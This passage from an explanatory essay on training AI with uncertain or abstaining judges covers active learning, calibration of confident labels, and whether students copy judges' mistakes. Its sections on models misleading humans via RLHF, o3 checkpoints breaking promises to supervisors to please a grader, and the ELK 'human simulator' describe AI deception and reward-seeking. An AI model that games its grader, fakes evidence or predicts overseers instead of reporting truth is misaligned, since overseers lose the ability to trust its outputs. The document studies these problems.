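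A developer who deletes the unanswered cases without recording them may lose this information. If the student has seen only a few speeds, it can't distinguish a gap in the labels where the judge was unsure from one where nobody asked.

### A search that compares abstention rates

Real judges don't go silent at a sharp edge. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, studied a judge who abstains some of the time and makes mistakes some of the time. Let Δ be the distance between a case and the true threshold. They considered three conditions:

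1. The judge abstains at least as often on a case near the threshold as on one farther away, and any label the judge gives is right at least half the time.
2. The judge answers at least a share f(Δ) of the time, where f does not fall as the distance grows. The answers are wrong at most ½(1 − CΔ^β) of the time, where C and β are constants. A larger β allows more errors near the threshold.
3. The judge answers exactly a share f(Δ) of the time, and f drops noticeably near the threshold. Whenever the distance shrinks by a third or more, the answer rate must fall by at least some fixed proportion.

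Their search starts with the whole range from 0 to 1 and repeatedly queries the judge at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Suppose the judge clearly answers more often at 0.25 than at 0.5. By condition 1, the threshold must be closer to 0.5 than to 0.25, so the search can discard everything below 0.25. If the judge answers more often at 0.75 than at 0.5, the search discards everything above 0.75.

The search also counts the "safe" and "spills" labels at the outer points and uses them if they show sooner which quarter of the range to discard. It then picks three new points in the remaining range and repeats the process. Each round leaves three-quarters of the range, so 14 rounds are enough to locate the threshold to within 0.01. The student doesn't need to know f, C or β in advance.

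To reach an error of ε, the number of questions is at most about

- ε^(−2β) / f(ε/2) under conditions 1 and 2
- 1 / f(ε/2) under conditions 1 and 3

ignoring constants and logarithms. If f(Δ) = Δ^α, these become ε^(−α−2β) and ε^(−α). With both exponents equal to 1 and an error of 0.01, the scale is 1,000,000 questions in the first case and 100 in the second.

The difference is so large because labels near the threshold are rare and unreliable. At a distance of 0.01, this judge answers about 1% of the time, so it takes about 100 questions to get one label. If C is 1, that label may be right only 50.5% of the time, and it takes about 10,000 labels to distinguish that from a coin toss. But the judge's answer rate doubles between distances of 0.01 and 0.02, which is much easier to detect.

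Yan and colleagues also compared two kinds of judge. One always answers but gives a random label with probability 1 − Δ. The other abstains with that probability and otherwise answers correctly. To reach an error of 0.01, the student needs on the order of 10,000 questions with the guessing judge and 100 with the abstaining one. Unlike a wrong label, an abstention never misleads the student under these conditions. This is a good reason to let judges say "I don't know" instead of making them guess, and to record when they say it.

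### When silence tells the student nothing

The advantage disappears if the abstention rate is constant. In a counterexample from Yan and colleagues, the judge abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Once the search narrows to that range, all three points have the same abstention rate, and the student must rely on the noisy labels.

A learner could still infer the middle of the stretch from its edges, as in the cup example, because condition 1 makes the judge's abstentions symmetric. But if a judge abstained 68% of the time on every case, there would be no edges to find. Real judges may also abstain asymmetrically. For example, a cautious reviewer might hesitate over many barely valid proofs but few barely invalid ones.

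The search also assumes that asking again gives the judge a fresh chance to answer. A person who couldn't follow a proof the first time probably won't follow it if asked again, although a developer could ask different people.

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, studied a judge who gives the same response every time, with each abstention still using up one question from the budget. Their student learns the right answers and the judge's pattern of abstention together. One of their two methods picks the case with the highest value of

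1 − r² − (1 − r)² Σ p²

where r is the estimated chance that the judge will abstain and the p's are the student's probabilities for the possible answers. If the student is undecided on a yes-or-no question, the score is 0.5 when the judge is certain to answer and 0 when the judge is certain to abstain. The highest score, 0.67, comes when the chance of abstention is one in three, because the student also wants to learn where the judge abstains.

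The student in Nguyen and colleagues' method therefore avoids the cases the judge will almost certainly not label, whereas the search by Yan and colleagues moves toward them. The methods differ because Nguyen and colleagues treat abstentions as unrelated to the right answers, so in their model an abstention wastes a question and gives no information about the answer.

### Cases the student can't learn

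Active learning can also fail when the judge knows the answer. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active-learning methods on questions about images, using five models and four datasets. The methods generally did no better than choosing questions at random, and sometimes did worse.

To find out why, the researchers trained a model on all the questions and tracked its confidence in the correct answers. For 25% to 30% of the questions in some datasets, that confidence stayed low throughout training. The active-learning methods picked many of these questions early and turned to easier ones only when the hard ones began to run out. Random selection included easier questions from the start.

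Karamcheti and colleagues call these questions collective outliers because they form groups that differ from the rest of the data. Some required the model to read text in the image, such as the first word on a car, or to use outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol. Others were underspecified, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

These groups call for different treatment. A person can easily read the word on a car, so the label is good and the problem is the student's ability. Current models can read text in images, so many of those questions would no longer be outliers. But a better student wouldn't help with a question that has several right answers. Uncertainty sampling can't tell the two groups apart, because the student is unsure in both cases.

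When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the 50% of questions that the model learned least from, active learning needed a third to a half as many labels as random selection. Removing 25% or 10% helped less. This supports some filtering before active learning begins, based on whether the model can learn a case rather than on how confident the judge is. Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about preference data. Neither result gives developers an easy way to identify unlearnable cases in advance, since Karamcheti and colleagues needed labels for all the questions to find them.

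Mallen and Belrose tried uncertainty sampling in their experiment on label budgets. After the student had trained on weak labels, they bought good labels for the questions it was least sure of. Accuracy is an average over three tasks:

| Budget, in good labels | Good labels for random questions | Good labels for questions the student was unsure of |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 70% |
| 257 | 77% | 79% |
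| 1,025 | 82% | 82% |

The tie at a budget of 65 means little, because the best plan there used only weak labels and left no good ones to assign. At 257, the 2-point gain was about the size of the variation between repeated runs. At 1,025, the best plan still used both kinds of label, so there were good labels to assign, but the method didn't help.

Putting two examples in the student's prompt during training, without choosing questions, raised accuracy to 75% at a budget of 65 and 84% at 1,025. Uncertainty sampling also slows a project because the judges can't start on the good labels until the first stage of training ends.

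### Near ties and clear winners

Three studies from 2026 tested active selection of preference labels, and they point in different directions.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for asking about near ties, since those are the pairs whose order is hardest to determine. But they don't rely on closeness alone. For each pair, they calculate

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated score gap|

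and ask about the pair with the highest value. If the estimated gap is 3 with a margin of error of 2, the result is −1, so the student already knows which answer is better. If the gap is 0.2 with a margin of 0.5, the result is 0.3, and another label could help.

In one simplified problem, the student must learn d separate preferences, all of them clear except one with a small gap of ε. A method that uses only the margin of error needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps requesting labels for every preference equally. Zhao and Jun's method needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 preferences and a gap of 0.1, the first method needs 10,000 labels and Zhao and Jun's needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

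Their method also beat five others at predicting people's choices in a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. Plain uncertainty sampling, which always picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap, lagged at first and then nearly caught up. In a test with artificial data, it did much worse than the rest because it used its labeling budget on 40 hard pairs that all depended on the same feature, and learned too little about the 60 easy ones.

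The theory assumes that a judge's judgments on a near tie are noisy but right more often than not, so enough of them will reveal the order. It also counts every wrongly ordered pair as an equal failure, although in practice mixing up two nearly equal answers does little harm.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got better results in *ActiveUltraFeedback* with pairs of answers that had a clear winner. Thirty language models answered each prompt, and a selection method chose two of the answers for an AI judge to compare. The researchers used the judge's preferences to fine-tune a language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gains over the untrained model in percentage points, with fine-tuning scores averaged over four benchmarks.

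| How the method chose each pair | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain in reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| One answer likely to be good, one likely to be bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |

The most uncertain comparisons were worse than random ones for fine-tuning and slightly better for reward modeling, though by less than the 2 points the researchers considered significant. Pairs with a large expected gap were better for both purposes. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs produced a better model than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones.

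This result supports part of the argument for filtering, since a judge is more likely to be sure about a pair with a clear winner. But Melikidze and colleagues kept every prompt and changed only which answers the judge compared. A developer could try the same with a hard task, keeping it in the data but replacing two similar answers with a strong one and a weak one. This would work only if the judge could tell which was better, and on a hard enough task, a judge may miss even a large difference in quality.

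*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that combined the two ideas. The method picked the prompts on which the student's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the widest estimated gap. It had no consistent advantage over random selection and took about 20 times as long per round.

The source of the answers may explain why wide gaps helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues. Melikidze and colleagues used thirty models of very different ability, which will produce both excellent and terrible answers to the same prompt. In the study by Oh and colleagues, the student wrote all the answers, so they probably differed much less.

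Active selection made training more stable for the weakest student, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. On harmlessness data, random selection sometimes caused the model's general abilities to collapse, and active selection prevented this. But active selection didn't make up for a bad judge. Several students trained with the weakest AI judge won over 90% of the comparisons it scored, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Oh and colleagues tested only one method of active selection, on models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger models.

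### Doubt far from the boundary

In the theories of Yan and colleagues and of Zhao and Jun, the judge's doubt arises near a true boundary, either between "yes" and "no" or between two equally good answers. On tasks too hard to judge, doubt often has another cause. A reviewer who can't follow one step of a 40-page proof will be unsure whether the proof is valid, even if that step fails completely. The student would be wrong to treat the reviewer's doubt as a sign that the proof is nearly valid.

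This could make the search discard the wrong part of the range. In the cup example, suppose the cup starts to spill at a speed of 0.1, but the judge can't tell what happens around 0.5 because those videos are too dark. The judge answers more often at 0.25 than at 0.5, so the search places the threshold above 0.25 and discards the lower speeds, including 0.1.

Confident errors also violate the theory's assumptions. Condition 1 requires the judge to be right at least half the time on every case, but the invented judge correctly grades only 20% of the answers with a hidden flaw, and is too sure of its grades on those answers to abstain.

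Developers can avoid some of this confusion by giving judges two ways to express doubt, as Christiano and colleagues did when they separated ties from pairs their contractors couldn't compare. The student can learn from "about equal" that a case is near the boundary, whereas "I can't tell" may mean only that the judge needs help. Bıyık and colleagues found in simulations that adding an "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers.

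## Are confident labels correct?

Every confidence filter relies on judges being more accurate when they are more confident. That is enough for the filter to remove errors efficiently. But to know how many errors remain, a developer also needs the judges to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the labels they give with 90% confidence are correct.

The invented judge is right on 84% of confident labels and 60% of uncertain ones, so filtering out the uncertain labels helps. But it keeps all 80 errors on answers with a hidden flaw, and these make up 73% of the errors that remain. Filtering helps only because hidden flaws are fairly rare, at 14% of the answers the judge is sure about. If they made up 47%, confident labels would be right only 60% of the time, no better than the judge's guesses.

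### People who are 95% sure

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the most direct tests of calibration on hard questions. Judges answered questions about science fiction stories they could not read. They relied on either a debate between two experts who had the story or a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The experts could show them short quotations. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both judges and experts, and GPT-4 replaced the human experts in some sessions.

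Judges stated a probability for each answer. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. This rule rewards judges for reporting their true confidence. Before the penalty, a judge who is 70% sure will average about −0.9 by saying so and −2.0 by claiming 99%.

Even so, judges who claimed 90% to 100% confidence were overconfident in every setting. After debates between people, judges were right 84% of the time overall and 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure. Discarding the less confident judgments would therefore have lowered the error rate only from 16% to 12%. Faulty questions contributed to about one in eight of the mistakes, so the judges' accuracy would have been a little higher with sound questions. But like the participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, they had the advantage of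 seeing each correct answer afterward.

Michael and colleagues hope that asking judges how unsure they are will let oversight "fail gracefully". A judge who can't follow a debate would report doubt instead of backing the wrong side. This depends on judges being well calibrated, and theirs were not at the high confidence levels a strict filter would keep.

The COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also found the worst overconfidence among the most confident judgments, those above 80%. It measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after a debate. After hearing a single adviser, they scored 0.335, worse than a constant 50%, although 60% of their answers were right.

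Calibration also varies between people. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the 21 human judges varied more in accuracy and calibration with a single adviser than with a debate, mainly because of cases where the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The same confidence cutoff could let through many more errors from some judges than from others.

Confidence can partly reflect how strong an impression something makes. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021), in *Emotion Ratings*, asked people to separate neutral sentences from emotional ones and found that they were more confident when the emotion seemed stronger. A forceful argument might similarly make someone judging a proof more confident. Replacing people with models would not avoid the problem, since *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models, too, are most overconfident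 on hard tests.

### Agreement and repetition

Developers who distrust judges' stated confidence can instead look at how strongly judges prefer one answer, whether other judges agree, or whether the same judge makes the same choice twice.

In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, the strength of a preference is a weak signal of whether another annotator would agree with it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared some annotators' preferences with another annotator's choice and found agreement only 3.65 percentage points higher for strong preferences than for weak ones. When the test reused the ratings that had produced the combined label, agreement was 100% at every strength, so a dataset's internal agreement can be misleading.

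*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring annotators by their self-consistency. In its model, an annotator judges some pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. When shown a pair with an obvious answer twice, an annotator who is always careful repeats their choice every time, one who is careful half the time repeats it 62.5% of the time, and one who always chooses at random repeats it 50% of the time. This check can expose tired or careless annotators, but, like Guo and Yang's filter, it can't catch a careful person who is reliably wrong.

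*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels don't record a preference, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In one dataset, the same person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, one person rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Across three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

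Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency was not just random noise that would average out. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. Another possibility is that people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. In that case, the filter would disproportionately keep people with extreme views, who aren't necessarily more accurate.

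Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that filtering can discard valid information. Developers often treat disputed cases as low quality, although some are disputed because they are complicated. Someone who prefers answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth learning. The researchers would exclude or give less weight to responses with no preference behind them, but if a question's wording changed the answers, they would improve the question. They also note that consistency doesn't make a label valid. A person who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may apply that reading consistently and still measure the wrong thing. They did not test whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

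### What approval training does to the judge's accuracy

A judge's accuracy also depends on who writes the answers. A student trained on a judge's approval may learn to make the kinds of errors that judge misses.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. On the story task, they used two kinds of reward model, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. On the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people checking code tended to write only a few easy tests.

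People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each story question, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
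| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the tests people thought to run. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't being lazy.

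After training, judges also marked more wrong story answers as correct with 100% confidence. On programs, the increase came mainly at 75% confidence, but the bonuses make those ratings hard to interpret. At 100% confidence, a right verdict paid $9 and a wrong one $1, while at 75% a right verdict paid $4 and a wrong one $2. Claiming 100% therefore paid more on average than claiming 75% for anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being right. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities.

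The story results probably exaggerate what ordinary RLHF would do. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The student received only the beginning of each story, which wasn't enough to determine the answer to about 86% to 88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

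They retested only the version with general chatbot preferences and did not repeat the human study, so they did not measure how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors were. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this and the other flaws explained most of the effect there.

In a forum version of the critique, the original authors reply that withholding the story from the reward model was realistic because people with limited time can't check a long source for every answer. This is a fair defense for tasks too hard to judge, where a reward model may be unable to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But it doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the student, which would often have more information than its judge on such tasks. The story results are therefore most relevant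 when the student can't do the task and the judge can't check it.

### Models that follow the grader

A model can learn to exploit a judge's errors without representing what the judge rewards, but training may also teach it to take the judge into account. In a July 2026 study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for this in copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training.

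The researchers trained two versions of each copy on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. In one set of documents, the automated grader that scores the model rewarded completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each model then worked on a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but could finish only by breaking that promise.

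| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model sided with the grader much more strongly. A second test, in which models could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later models followed the grader's preference more, but the increase was clear on only two of the four main tests, and results on the other two were mixed.

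The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so it was already breaking most of its promises. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior. This suggests that good behavior in such a model may depend on what it expects the grader to reward.

The experiment used beliefs about an automated grader, so it does not show that a model can predict where a human judge will be confidently wrong. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pursues a flawed grader's approval will favor what looks correct over what is correct.

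### When the student searches for high scores

A student can find its judge's confident errors without any information about the judge, by trying many answers and learning from those that score well. Suppose the student can write either a correct answer that the invented judge will find hard, or a polished answer with a hidden flaw. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect hard answers, it would approve the correct one 60% of the time. It misses 80% of hidden flaws, so it would approve the flawed answer 80% of the time, and training on approval would favor that answer.

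As the student writes more flawed answers, flawed answers make up a larger share of those the judge labels confidently. Once that share reaches 47%, the judge's confident labels are no more accurate than its uncertain ones. The judge also reports less doubt, because the student writes fewer answers that look hard. A developer who looked only at the judge's confidence would think supervision was improving.

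When a label is marked uncertain, the developer at least knows it may be wrong. If the judge is unsure about 300 grades, the developer can withhold the reward on those answers, get the judge help, or avoid relying on the student for that kind of work.

Approval training can make this warning less common by changing how answers sound. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 25 people decide whether to trust an AI's answers about obscure capital cities or look them up later. People trusted about 90% of the answers that began with an expression of certainty, and about the same share of plain statements. When the AI sounded unsure, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also found that annotators in preference datasets were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Training on those preferences can therefore teach a model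 to drop the phrases that would have made a judge check its work.

### The same errors under the other policies

A defender of filtering can reply that confident errors also harm the alternatives to filtering. Training on all 1,000 labels keeps the same 80 confident errors, though they would make up 8% of the training set instead of 11%. Weighting and rerouting also miss these errors if they rely on the judge's doubt. Confirmation bias can make even an assisted judge more confident in a wrong answer.

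The reply is largely right. Errors among confident labels are a reason not to rely on a filter that discards uncertain ones, but they aren't by themselves a reason to keep the uncertain labels.

Keeping the uncertain labels might still offset some of the damage. On answers with a hidden flaw, a rule that approves polished work matches 80 labels and a rule that approves sound work matches 20, so the polish rule leads by 60. As in the earlier example of textbook-style proofs, if the judge's guesses are unrelated to polish, the soundness rule matches about 30 more of the 300 uncertain labels than the polish rule does, which would cut the lead to about 30. If polish also sways the guesses, the lead could grow instead.

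To find confident errors, someone has to check labels the judge was sure of. For AI outputs, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) suggests grouping them by confidence and checking a sample from every group. Suppose the developer can pay an expert to check 100 of the invented judge's labels. Checking 100 uncertain ones would find about 40 errors, none of them on answers with a hidden flaw. Checking 100 confident ones would find only about 16 errors, but about 11 of those would be on flawed answers, enough to reveal the judge's blind spot.

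## Does the trained model copy the judge's mistakes?

A wrong label does lasting damage only if the student learns the mistake. Random mistakes have no pattern to learn, but when mistakes follow a pattern, a student that learns the pattern will match the labels better than one that learns the right answers. So whether to train on the invented judge's 300 uncertain grades depends more on whether the student can predict which grades are wrong than on how many are wrong.

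### Better at first, then worse

With unlimited labels, a student trained only to match its judge should copy the judge exactly, including its mistakes, so its PGR would be zero. Real training uses limited data and usually stops early enough for the student to do better than the judge.

In their 2023 experiments, Burns and colleagues saw signs of copying during training. On the ChatGPT preference data, students much larger than their judges often improved at first and then got worse, well before finishing one pass through the training examples. Models usually overfit by memorizing examples they have seen many times, but these students had seen each example at most once, so they were instead learning how the judge tended to answer. When judge and student were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

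Using the true answers to stop training at the best moment raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference data and 15 on the language questions. A developer without those answers could stop when the student best matches the judge's labels. On the language questions, this left PGR 10 points lower than stopping at the best moment, because a student learning the judge's mistakes still appears to be improving by that measure.

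The students also agreed with their judges more often than copying right answers alone could explain. Suppose a judge is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 75%. Even if the student copies every right answer, it must also copy the judge's mistakes on at least 15% of the questions. The confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, reduced agreement mainly where the judge was wrong. In a few settings, the student matched the true answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on.

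Larger students copied fewer of the judge's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has trouble fitting a smaller model's errors, at least with limited data. This encouraging result may not hold for human judges, because language models are trained to predict an enormous amount of human writing but not the outputs of a particular small model. The researchers warned that this difference could make their results look too good. Their warning is more relevant now because models have become much more capable since 2023.

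### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of mistake matters by building artificial judges from the internal features that a GPT-4-family model produced for a set of science questions. Each judge was a simple classifier that used only some of the features. The student was the same kind of classifier but used all of them, so it could reproduce the judge's answers by ignoring the extra features.

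| Mistakes in the labels | Result |
|---|---|
| The judge's own | The student did little better than the judge |
| Random, at the same error rate | The student became much more accurate than the labels |
| The judge's own, plus random ones | The student came close to the judge's accuracy without the random mistakes |

The last row is the most relevant to uncertain labels, because training removed the random noise but kept the judge's own mistakes. If a person guesses about hard-to-judge work by applying a flawed rule somewhat inconsistently, collecting more of their guesses will teach the student the flawed rule more precisely.

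The team then trained students on ordinary language tasks, using several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of errors. The results varied widely. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak model's errors, they often improved and then overfitted. When the labels were wrong on the longest questions, students overfitted much sooner, since length is a very easy pattern to learn. The researchers point out that it is easy to invent errors that a student will overcome, and that those errors may be nothing like the ones people make.

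In the most extreme test, every question included an added sentence that gave the judge's verdict and asked what the student thought. The student could match every label by repeating the verdict. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss, although the confidence loss still helped on several tasks. Developers wouldn't include the verdict in practice, but a student that could predict it perfectly would be in much the same position.

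### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) takes this worry to an extreme with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose footage looks best. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. A system that predicts this footage correctly must in some sense represent that the diamond will be gone. The developers therefore train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

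The training could produce either of two models. One reports, in human terms, what the system has worked out. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that answer. If the camera shows a convincing fake, the first model answers that the diamond is gone, while the second answers that it is safe.

Christiano and colleagues first consider training only on questions that people can answer confidently, as a confidence filter does. They find it plausible that the model would then answer harder questions honestly too. However, if people are right about every question in the training set, a model that answers truthfully and a simulator that predicts the judge's answers will give the same answers on that set and have the same loss. Discarding uncertain cases therefore removes bad labels but doesn't make training favor the truthful model over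 the simulator.

Training would then produce whichever model is easier to learn. That could be the simulator, because a capable system may already have a good model of how people think. It might also be simpler to imitate human reasoning than to translate a complicated picture of the world into human terms.

Any mistake that remains in the labels favors the simulator over the truthful model, because only the simulator reproduces it. The table shows this for the invented judge. Here the simulator gives each answer the judge's most likely grade, and the judge's few slips on routine answers are random.

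| Training set | Labels a truthful model matches | Labels a simulator matches |
|---|---|---|
| The 700 confident labels | 590 | 650 |
| All 1,000, if the guesses on hard work err at random | 770 | 830 |
| All 1,000, if the student can predict every guess | 770 | 950 |

The simulator leads by 60 labels after filtering because it predicts how hidden flaws fool the judge. Adding guesses with random errors leaves the lead at 60, because the simulator gives the right answer whenever the judge probably would. The same guesses would count against a cruder rule, such as approving whatever looks polished. Adding guesses that follow a pattern raises the simulator's lead to 180.

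Helping the judge makes the judge harder to simulate, but a student can still do it. If an assistant helps people notice more kinds of tampering, a student that simulates unaided people will get some of the new labels wrong, while one that simulates people with the assistant will get them right. This second student will differ from a truthful model only on tampering that even the assisted people would miss, which is where the developer most needs truthful answers.

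Christiano and colleagues suggest several remedies for mistakes in the labels, most of which involve discarding doubtful labels. A developer could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. An AI critic could point out ways the person might be wrong, and it would be fine if this often left the person too unsure to judge. The developer could also find the few labels that most influence the student's behavior and recheck or discard them.

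In the worst case, these remedies would have to work extremely well. If the truthful model takes 10,000 examples to learn, the error rate should be well below 1 in 10,000, and Christiano and colleagues discuss rates as low as one in a billion. Confident labels from both the invented judge and the real judges in the New York University debates are wrong far more often than that.

However, the thought experiment counts a method as a failure if anyone can describe a plausible case in which it fails, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces simulators. The students in the 2023 experiments copied some of their judges' mistakes and corrected others, so real training seems to produce something between a simulator and a model that reports the truth. A student with a strong enough tendency toward the truth could also learn to answer correctly despite some mistakes in the labels.

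### When correct neighbors override wrong labels

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) worked out conditions under which a student will correct its judge's mistakes (pseudolabel correction) and conditions under which it will also do well on cases the judge never labeled (coverage expansion).

Their theory is about neighbors, which are similar cases, such as paraphrases of the same text. If a student gives neighbors the same answer, it can't copy a wrong label on one case without also getting that case's correctly labeled neighbors wrong. Copying an isolated mistake would therefore make the student match fewer of its training labels overall.

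For correction to work, the wrongly labeled cases have to be mixed in among correctly labeled ones. Lang and colleagues measure this with a number, c. For any large enough group of correctly labeled cases that the student gets right, the fraction of wrongly labeled cases that border the group must be greater than c times the fraction of correctly labeled cases that belong to it.

For example, suppose 100 programs all contain a bug, and the judge labels 80 of them correctly and 20 wrongly. Let c be 0.9. If the student gets 72 (90%) of the 80 right, those 72 must border more than 0.9 × 90% = 81% of the wrongly labeled programs, which is at least 17 of the 20. The student treats neighbors alike, so it gets those 17 right too. It makes at most 8 + 3 = 11 mistakes, compared with the judge's 20.

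The general result for such a student is

student's error rate ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the judge's error rate and D is the share of the judge's labels with which the student disagrees. The student is sure to beat the judge if D is less than 1.5cα. In the example, if the student disagrees with 25% of the labels, the formula guarantees an error rate of at most 18%, which is looser than the direct count. The theory also requires the judge to be right more than half the time within each class of cases. A more general version covers students that treat most neighbors alike, but it needs more than a few weak links between correct and incorrect labels.

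Unlabeled cases need enough neighbors of both kinds. Suppose the student is wrong on a share m of them. It must then also get at least a share cm of the correctly labeled cases wrong, and so disagree with their labels. It is right on the remaining 1 − m, so it must also be right on at least a share c(1 − m) of the wrongly labeled cases, and disagree with those labels too. Altogether,

D ≥ (1 − α)cm + αc(1 − m)

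which rearranges to

m ≤ (D − cα) / [c(1 − 2α)]

With the same numbers as before, the student would be wrong on at most 13% of the unlabeled cases. (If the condition holds only for groups above a certain size, the guarantee can't be tighter than that size.)

This is the best theoretical argument for discarding uncertain labels, since the student can learn about hard cases from labeled neighbors. A proof that presents a familiar argument in unfamiliar notation may have many neighbors the judge could grade, but one that depends on a new technique may have none. The student also seems unlikely to correct the invented judge's errors on answers with a hidden flaw. The judge misgrades 80% of these answers, so it has probably also misgraded the nearest neighbors of any answer it got wrong.

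Lang and colleagues tested the theory on movie reviews. Their judge was a rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" appeared more often. Otherwise, it abstained. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of the text. The table gives the student's worst result from five runs.

| True sentiment | Estimated c for correction | Rule's error where it gave a label | Student's error on those reviews | Student's error where the rule abstained |
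|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected many of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews, where c was high, but made no net improvement on positive reviews, where c was lower. It also did much better than guessing on reviews the rule had skipped. These results fit the theory, but they come from one small test with a two-word rule. Estimating c also required the true labels, so a developer couldn't check the condition this way on work nobody can judge.

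The student's representation matters as much as the labels. A student given only word counts could learn the two-word rule itself. It would then match every label, including the mistaken ones, and have no basis for classifying the other reviews. The experiment that put the judge's verdict in the question had the same problem.

### Shortcuts and missing features

A judge can also rely on a shortcut, such as telling cows from camels by whether the background is a pasture or a desert. The shortcut fails when a cow stands in a desert. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) tested whether students overcome this kind of bias in their judges in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* They used pairs of vision models and four sets of images in which exceptions to the pattern made up at most 5% of the original training data.

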